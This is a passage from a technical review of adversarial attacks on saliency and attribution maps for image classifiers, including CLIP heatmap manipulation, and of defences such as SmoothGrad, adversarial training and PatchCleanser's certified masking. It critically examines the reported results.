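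The low access requirement still matters. Many services would refuse to reveal their weights, but one that returns a heatmap with every prediction would provide most of what this attack needs.

### Vision-language models

Babadi and Karimipour attacked CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text as vectors in a shared space. CLIP classifies a picture by choosing the label whose text vector is most similar to the picture's vector. A heatmap can show how similar each tile of the picture is to a particular text.

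Babadi and Karimipour's attack, X-Shift, changes a limited number of pixels to make a group of tiles more similar to an unrelated text, such as "ground", while trying to keep the overall label, such as "bench". In the introduction, they claim that the attack needs no access to the model's parameters or architecture, but their algorithm uses the gradient of its objective at every step, and an attacker would ordinarily need the weights to compute it. CLIP's weights are public, so the attack is practical, but it requires much more access than the one by Pesce and colleagues.

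They tested three versions of CLIP on three collections of pictures. To compare two heatmaps, they divided the number of top-scoring tiles that appear in both maps by the number that appear in either. The last column shows the approximate share of top tiles that stayed the same, calculated from this ratio.

| Pictures | Overlap across the three models | Top tiles that stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
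| ImageNet | 0.45–0.55 | 62–71% |
| MS-COCO | 0.56–0.61 | 71–76% |
| Flickr30k | 0.73–0.87 | 84–93% |

On average, most of the top tiles therefore remained top tiles after the attack, especially on Flickr30k. Some example maps change strikingly, but the averages do not support the conclusion that an attacker can manipulate the explanations arbitrarily.

The measure also may not capture the explanation of the predicted label, because Babadi and Karimipour define it using the map for "a target concept", which seems to mean the attacker's text. If so, a change in the "ground" map does not show that the "bench" map has become misleading. Selvaraju and colleagues' dog-and-cat picture raised a similar difficulty, because the maps they examined were not for the label the network reported.

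The evidence that predictions stayed the same also has a weakness. The largest change in any class probability averaged no more than 0.004, but in a separate comparison, ordinary attacks changed CLIP's label without moving any probability by more than 0.0014. The probabilities are evidently so evenly spread that a tiny change can alter the label. However, Babadi and Karimipour report that X-Shift preserved the label in that comparison, where it changed pixels by at most 4/255 of the brightness range.

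In their test of the attack's components, the version without the term designed to move the heatmap produced the lowest overlap, 0.72, compared with 0.79 for the full attack. Lower overlap means a larger change, so the full attack moved the map less, which contradicts the paper's text. The experiments show that CLIP's heatmaps can shift under attack, but not that this term causes the shift.

Perturbations made for one version of CLIP had some effect on the others. Those made on ViT-B/32 gave overlaps of 0.59 and 0.63 when tested on the other two models. Those made on ViT-L/14 gave an overlap of 0.86 on ViT-B/32, so an attacker without the target model's weights would depend heavily on which substitute was available.

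### Is a changed map a wrong map?

Ghorbani and colleagues object to calling attribution methods broken. A gradient map describes how sensitive the score is to changes in one picture. The perturbed picture is a different input, so its map can differ from the original's and still be correct. They therefore conclude that the fragility comes from the network, not the method.

The two-input example supports them. At (1.01, 1.00), the gradient correctly indicates that raising $x_1$ slightly raises the output and raising $x_2$ slightly does nothing. But it is a poor explanation of the output, because it would be a mistake to conclude from it that the output depends on $x_1$. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output only from 1.01 to 1.00, because the output then equals $x_2$.

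The experiments with faint perturbations mostly compare one map with another, which cannot show whether either map is faithful. Covering the newly highlighted area of each attacked picture would be more informative. If the network still labelled the trailer truck correctly with the cloud covered, the map would have misled a user about what the label depended on.

The security problem remains whether or not the map accurately shows the network's local sensitivity. Dombrowski and colleagues could give a picture almost any map they chose without noticeably changing the picture or the network's outputs, so a doctor who relies on that map can be misled.

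An earlier experiment by Kindermans and colleagues, which Dombrowski and colleagues describe, avoids the objection almost entirely. It adds a constant to every input and adjusts the network's first layer to cancel it. Suppose a model computes $2x$ and the input is 3. Adding 10 to every input and changing the model to $2x - 20$ leaves the output at 6. The gradient is 2 in both cases, but multiplying it by the input gives 6 before the change and 26 after. The two models process the data the same way, so this difference comes from the attribution method.

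The objection is stronger for some manipulated models than for others. A fine-tuned network may use different pixels, so its new map could be correct. In the earlier example, the model that reads $x_1$ and the model that reads $x_2$ each have an accurate map, even though they agree on every real picture. The explanation fails more clearly for the wrapper, because LIME describes the answers to its own altered queries and not the decisions that affect real people.

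Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, propose changing the definition of robustness to separate faults in the attribution method from faults in the network. Under their definition, two pictures count as similar only if both their pixels and their scores for the predicted class are close:

$$|F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde{x})| \le \delta \quad \text{and} \quad \|\tilde{x} - x\|_2 \le \rho$$

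Here $F_y$ is the score of the predicted class, and $\delta$ and $\rho$ are limits the tester chooses. The new measure is the average distance between the original picture's map and the maps of similar pictures. A low value means the method is robust.

Kiourti and colleagues found similar pictures by training a separate generative adversarial network for each original, using about 1,500 copies of it. This took about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 picture and three minutes for a 224×224 chest X-ray. They tested eight attribution methods on digits, CIFAR-10 pictures and chest X-rays, using a well-trained and a poorly trained classifier for each dataset. Their measure ranked the methods in the same order for both classifiers, but an older measure of sensitivity did not.

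That consistency is useful for comparing methods, but the definition does not settle the dispute. The two inputs to the $\max$ function are close together and have identical outputs, so they count as similar, but their gradient maps differ completely because the function has a corner. The definition also does not exclude the pictures made by Dombrowski and colleagues, who designed their attack to hold the outputs constant.

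The limit on the score is also loose in practice. Kiourti and colleagues show examples with $\delta = 5$, and a fall of 5 in one class's score divides its odds against any other class by about 148. The printed training objective penalises pictures whose score has fallen by less than $\delta$ instead of those whose score has fallen by more, which is the reverse of the stated aim. This may be a misprint, since they report generated pictures whose scores stay within the limit.

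An average is also the wrong measure for security, because an attacker needs only one picture whose map changes. An attribution method could score well on typical pictures similar to the original and still fail on one chosen to defeat it.

Kiourti and colleagues also compared robustness with fidelity, which measures whether removing sets of pixels changes the score as much as their attributions predict. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity. Integrated Gradients was less robust but had higher fidelity.

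## Making attributions harder to manipulate

An attacker can change an attribution map without changing the label because a network's gradient can change sharply between nearly identical images. Most defences smooth the gradient, either when computing the map or while training the network, and are aimed mainly at faint perturbations. Other defences protect the label from patches without using a map.

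### Smoothing the gradient

SmoothGrad makes these turns gentler by averaging the gradient over noisy copies of a picture. In the earlier example of $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the plain gradient flipped completely between the inputs (1.01, 1.00) and (1.00, 1.01). Suppose each copy adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to both values. Then $x_1$ is the larger value in about 53% of copies of the first input and 47% of copies of the second, so the averaged gradient moves only from (0.53, 0.47) to (0.47, 0.53).

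Replacing ReLU with softplus has almost the same effect without any noise. The function becomes

$$x_2 + \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(1 + e^{\beta(x_1 - x_2)}\right)$$

With $\beta = 10$, the gradient moves from (0.52, 0.48) to (0.48, 0.52), but the output rises from 1.01 to about 1.07. With $\beta = 100$, the output is closer, at 1.013, but the gradient changes more, from (0.73, 0.27) to (0.27, 0.73). A defender could keep the ReLU network for labels and use a softplus copy only for maps, but the maps would then describe a slightly different function from the one that produces the labels.

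Smoothing makes the attack harder but not impossible. An attacker would have to make $x_2$ exceed $x_1$ by about 0.18 instead of 0.01 to turn the averaged gradient as far as (0.1, 0.9). SmoothGrad also needs one backward pass per noisy copy, and its maps had low fidelity in the comparison by Kiourti and colleagues.

### Penalising changes in attribution

Jiefeng Chen and others proposed robust attribution regularisation in 2019. It trains the network itself to have stable attributions, by minimising

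$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(x, y) + \lambda \max_{x'} \left\|\mathrm{IG}(x, x')\right\|_1\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the training loss and $x'$ is any picture within a small distance of $x$. $\mathrm{IG}(x, x')$ uses Integrated Gradients to divide the change in loss from $x$ to $x'$ among the pixels, and the L1 norm $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of the pixels' shares.

The absolute values matter because attributions can cancel. If one pixel raises the loss by 3 and another lowers it by 3, the loss stays the same but the penalty is 6. Without the absolute values, the attributions would sum to $\ell(x', y) - \ell(x, y)$, by completeness. With $\lambda = 1$, the objective would then be the highest loss on any nearby picture, as in ordinary adversarial training. Adversarial training therefore does not penalise changes that cancel in the loss, even if they rearrange the map.

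The extra protection slows training because each step has to find a bad $x'$, compute several gradients along a path, and then differentiate the result again to update the weights.

### Why adversarial training produces sparse maps

Written out, the objective of adversarial training is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(x + \delta, y; \theta)\right]$$

Networks trained with this objective tend to have sparse gradient maps, with most of the attribution on a few pixels, even though the objective doesn't include the maps. A linear score $w \cdot x$ suggests why. If each pixel can change by at most $\epsilon$, the worst perturbation lowers the score by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. Since $w$ is the gradient of the score, training against that perturbation acts like a penalty on the gradient's L1 norm.

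An L1 penalty tends to make some weights zero. Suppose a score has to reach 1 on a picture whose two pixels have the values 1 and 0.5. The weights (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.4) both achieve this. Their L1 norms are 1 and 1.2, so the L1 penalty is lower when the second pixel has no weight. A penalty on the squared weights is lower when both pixels are used, because the sums of squares are 1 and 0.8.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a version of this for two-layer ReLU networks with two classes. They let the numbers of training pictures and hidden units grow while $\epsilon$ and the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, shrink in proportion. Among the classifiers with the lowest possible expected loss, the training objective then selects one that minimises

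$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1 \, d\mu(x) + \alpha [f]_{\mathcal{B}}$$

The first term is the average L1 norm of the input gradient over the data. The second measures the network's complexity, and $\alpha$ is the limiting ratio of the weight decay to $\epsilon$.

The theorem assumes that training gets very close to the best possible weights. It does not cover deep networks, and it concerns a variant of adversarial training that matches the usual one only for certain losses. Lunk and colleagues therefore measured the gradients of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. On both, adversarial training lowered the gradient's L1 norm and left more of its values below a fixed threshold. Hoyer sparsity, which ignores the gradient's overall size, also rose. This is stronger evidence than the threshold count, which would also rise if the whole gradient shrank.

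Two further experiments support the L1 explanation. Weight decay alone did not increase Hoyer sparsity, and neither did adversarial training that limited the perturbation's Euclidean length instead of the change to each pixel. Limiting the Euclidean length corresponds to a different penalty on the gradient.

### Sharper maps and stability

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compares ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with a smoothing block. The block blurs each feature map with a 3×3 Gaussian filter, mixes the blurred maps and adds the result to the originals. The table gives the results for plain gradient maps. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. The Gini index measures sparsity, from 0 for a uniform map to nearly 1 for a map with a single bright pixel.

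| Pictures | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Gini index (higher is sparser) | Relative output stability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 11.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 13.12 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 |
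| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 2.74 |
| ImageNette | Adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 2.88 |
| ImageNette | Adversarial, smoothed | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser, and adding random noise to the picture changed them less. But it worsened relative output stability on all three datasets. That score is the largest relative change in the map, divided by the change in class scores, among nearby pictures with the same label.

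The division makes the score hard to interpret. Suppose a perturbation changes a map by 0.6 and the class scores by 2, which gives a score of 0.3. If training halves the change in the map to 0.3 but cuts the change in the class scores to 0.5, the score doubles to 0.6 even though the map is more stable. Adversarial training aims to reduce changes in the output, so the division may account for part of the apparent loss of stability. Sparse maps may also score badly because the formula divides each pixel's change by its original attribution, which is close to zero for most pixels.

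The smoothing block reversed most of the loss on Fashion-MNIST and ImageNette but almost none of it on CIFAR-10. In the main results, the smoothed networks still scored slightly worse than the ordinary ones on every dataset, for both plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. Some differences are also too small to trust. For Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, the smoothed network's score is 4.36 in one of the paper's tables and 4.16 in another, a gap nearly as large as the 0.23 difference between ordinary and adversarial training.

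Accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points on the two datasets of small images and by 26 to 30 points on ImageNette. On ImageNette, the gain against PGD was only about 11 to 12 points, even though the attack could change each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range.

Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate plain gradient maps from 1 to 5. The average rating for "trust" was 2.02 with ordinary training, 3.08 with adversarial training and 3.14 with smoothing added. When the students saw the three maps side by side, 58% chose the smoothed one as the easiest to understand. However, the students trusted the classifications more when the maps came from less accurate networks. The study did not test whether the maps helped them notice a wrong label.

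Sparse maps also make concentrated attributions a less reliable sign of attack, because an adversarially trained network concentrates its attributions even on clean pictures. With Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, removing the highest-ranked pixels also reduced the network's output more after adversarial training than after ordinary training. Jha and colleagues' masking test already raised many false alarms on an ordinary network, and it could raise even more on adversarially trained ones. A detector that looks for one dense cluster might work better, because the bright pixels in a sparse map aren't necessarily close together.

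### Do these repairs work on patches?

The most direct evidence concerns SmoothGrad, because the patch detector Jujutsu uses it. When a patch was kept out of the SmoothGrad map, the attack failed on most pictures, but Dutta and Zhang's inconspicuous patches still evaded Jujutsu.

Researchers have also tested patches on adversarially trained networks, but they measured the effect on predicted labels and not on attribution maps. The patches from ImageNet-Patch rarely made these networks predict the target label, but they still lowered the networks' accuracy. These patches were optimised against other networks, so an attacker who optimised against the adversarially trained ones could probably do better.

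Bhusal and colleagues used random noise and PGD, and Lunk and colleagues also used PGD in their main experiments. Neither study shows whether an adversarially trained network's attribution map would highlight a patch that an attacker had optimised to stay hidden. Robust attribution regularisation does not settle this either, because its penalty covers only images close to the original. A patch can change a pixel across the whole brightness range, far outside the region where any of this training constrains the gradient.

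### Two rounds of masking

*PatchCleanser* describes a defence that covers every place a patch could be, so an attacker gains nothing by keeping the patch out of a heatmap. It works with any classifier and needs only its predicted labels.

The defender first sets a limit on the width of the patch, $p$. For a picture $n$ pixels wide and $k$ mask positions along each side, the masks move in steps of $s$ pixels and have width $m$:

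$$s = \left\lceil \frac{n - p + 1}{k} \right\rceil, \qquad m = p + s - 1$$

For a 224×224 picture, a 32×32 patch (2% of the area) and six positions per side, $s$ is 33 and $m$ is 64. This gives 36 overlapping masks of 64×64 pixels, at least one of which covers the entire patch. Along one side, for example, the second mask begins 33 pixels from the edge. A patch that begins before that point ends within the first 64 pixels, which the first mask covers.

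The defence then works as follows:

1. Apply each mask separately and classify the 36 masked pictures. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, find the most common label and take each mask that gave a different one. Keep that mask in place and add every mask in the set as a second mask.
3. If all the pictures with two masks agree with the dissenting label, return it.
4. If no dissenting label passes, return the most common label from the first round.

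In the photograph of the banana and the toaster sticker, most masks would leave the sticker visible, and the classifier would predict "toaster". It would predict "banana" if a mask covered the sticker. Adding a second mask to the picture with the sticker covered should still result in "banana", so the defence returns that label even though only a minority of the single masks produced it.

The guarantee applies to a picture if the classifier labels its clean version correctly under every pair of masks. With 36 masks there are 666 combinations, including single masks. An attacked picture whose patch lies under a mask is identical to the clean picture with the same mask, so the attacker cannot change its label. This rules out every way of returning a wrong label:

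- All 36 masks cannot agree on a wrong label, because at least one removes the patch and gives the correct one.
- A wrong dissenting label cannot pass the second round, because one of the second masks removes the patch and breaks the agreement.
- A wrong label cannot win by being the most common one, because the correct label would then be a dissenter and would pass the second round.

The proof holds even if the attacker knows the defence and the network's weights. Neither the masking test of Jha and colleagues nor the saliency-based methods for removing patches offer such a guarantee.

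### How much the guarantee covers

Certified accuracy is the share of labelled test pictures that meet this condition. The defended classifier's accuracy on that test set is at least this high under any attack within the stated limits. Certified accuracy does not guarantee that the classifier labels a new photograph correctly, because checking the condition requires knowing the correct label.

The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet against one square patch placed anywhere in the picture. The model is a vision transformer that classified 84.8% of clean pictures correctly without the defence.

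| Largest patch | Share of picture | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% square | 1% | 66.4% |
| 32×32 | 2% | 62.1% |
| 3% square | 3% | 59.0% |
| 64×64 | 8% | 46.1% |
| 112×112 | 25% | 20.5% |

At the 2% size, the defence lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, to 83.9%. The best earlier certified defence had a certified accuracy of 26.0% and classified only 54.6% of clean pictures correctly. The earlier defences relied on networks with small receptive fields, which limit how far a patch's influence can spread but also how much of an object each feature can use.

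The guarantee has a serious gap for larger patches. The white-box patches in *Adversarial Patch* had to cover about 10% of the picture to succeed reliably, and a square of that size is wider than 64 pixels. The guarantee would therefore cover fewer than half of the ImageNet pictures.

The standard guarantee also assumes a single square patch. To handle two patches, the defence must try combinations of masks in each round. In a test on 500 ImageNet pictures, certified accuracy was 45.8% against two patches each covering 1% of the picture, compared with 63.2% against one patch covering 2%. Against any rectangle covering up to 1% of the picture, it was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% for a square. Certified accuracy falls gradually as the defender assumes a larger patch, but the guarantee doesn't hold if the real patch is larger than assumed. He, Ma and colleagues showed in *DorPatch* (2024) that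 attacks outside these assumptions can obtain false certificates for wrong labels.

The defence is also slow, taking 0.67 seconds per picture with 36 masks. A faster setting with fewer masks took 0.08 seconds but reduced certified accuracy for a 2% patch to 44.3%. Fewer masks have to be larger, so they hide more of the object.

*PatchDEMUX* (2025), which adapts the method to multi-label pictures, still describes it as the state of the art for single-label ones. Later that year, Lyu, Lin and colleagues claimed in *CertMask* up to 13.4 percentage points more certified accuracy with a single round of masking. Their masks cover every possible patch location exactly $k$ times. If the labels disagree and one label appears exactly $k$ times, the defence returns that label, on the reasoning that it came from the masks that removed the patch.

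This rule avoids the growth in the number of mask pairs, but an attacker who controlled the labels of the other masked pictures could make a wrong label appear exactly $k$ times too. The second round in *PatchCleanser* is designed to resolve such cases.

The guarantee depends heavily on the type of picture. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied the two-round defence to German road signs, with patches covering 2.4% of the picture. It certified only 1.7% of pictures on a small convolutional network and 4.8% on a ResNet-50. On the small network, a mask at the border gave an error rate of about 3%, but any one of the four central masks gave 50% to 59%. A central mask can hide the digits that distinguish a limit of 30 from one of 80, and the defence certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs.

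They then trained the networks on pictures with pairs of the defence's masks, choosing central masks more often. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% and 60.0%. This did not weaken the guarantee, because the defence and certification stayed the same. The table shows the effect on the ResNet-50.

| Training | Clean pictures, with defence | Certified | Patched pictures, no defence | Patched pictures, with defence |
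|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| With masks | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

With ordinary training, the defence slightly reduced accuracy on patched signs because the network could not recognise the masked signs. The study was small. Saxena and colleagues trained each network only once and tested only 2,000 pictures. They optimised the patches against the undefended network and do not say how many of the newly certified pictures were speed-limit signs, which are the hardest to recognise without their centre.

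### Comparing regions with training pictures

Certified defences protect the label but do not explain it. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) tried to improve both robustness and explanations in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*. They built classifiers that choose a label by comparing the image with training pictures. These comparisons also serve as the explanation, so there is no separate heatmap to manipulate.

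Their classifiers start with the 50 training pictures whose ResNet-50 features are most similar to the new picture's. They divide each picture into a 7×7 grid and rank the 50 again using only the five best-matching pairs of important regions. The most common label among the top 20 becomes the prediction. For a picture of a hen with a toaster patch, a simple nearest-neighbour classifier that compared whole pictures predicted "toaster". One of their classifiers, EMD-Corr, matched the hen's head and neck with those in other pictures without using the patch.

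The researchers pasted a toaster patch made for ResNet-50 into all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures.

| Classifier | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy on patched pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 55.04% |
| Nearest neighbours, whole pictures | 74.77% | 59.30% |
| EMD-Corr | 74.93% | 59.43% |
| CHM-Corr | 74.40% | 59.86% |

CHM-Corr did best on the patched pictures, but it recovered only 4.8 of the 21 percentage points that ResNet-50 lost. Comparing whole pictures accounts for 4.3 of those 4.8 points, so matching regions added little. The patch was also optimised against ResNet-50's usual output, not against these classifiers. Since the classifiers use features from the same network, an adaptive attack could make the patch resemble regions of real toasters in the training set.

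Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether the explanations helped people, using ordinary pictures without patches. Participants saw a picture and the classifier's label and confidence, and decided whether the label was correct. Half the labels were wrong. About 60 people used each method on each dataset.

On a set of bird species that most people find hard to tell apart, people correctly judged the classifier's labels 69.7% of the time with CHM-Corr's explanations and 65.5% of the time with ResNet-50, which gave no explanation. The gain came from rejecting more wrong labels (53.5% compared with 41.2%), though CHM-Corr users also accepted slightly fewer correct ones (86.0% compared with 89.9%). People whose explanations showed whole nearest neighbours rejected only 33.2% of wrong labels, fewer than those who saw no explanation.

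If a classifier were right on 85% of the bird pictures, roughly the real figure, and users accepted and rejected labels at the same rates as before, CHM-Corr users would be right about 81% of the time and ResNet-50 users about 83%. Both groups would do better by accepting every label. The explanations are therefore more useful where missing an error does much more harm than questioning a correct label.

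On ordinary ImageNet pictures, people were most accurate with no explanation, scoring 81.6%, compared with 78.9% for EMD-Corr and 77.2% for CHM-Corr. Each group saw different pictures and different errors, so the explanations may not have caused the gap. The researchers also simulated a team in which the classifier handled the pictures it was confident about and people judged the rest. This raised CHM-Corr's accuracy on ImageNet from 85.4% to 87.9%, but a team using ResNet-50 without explanations reached 88.6%.
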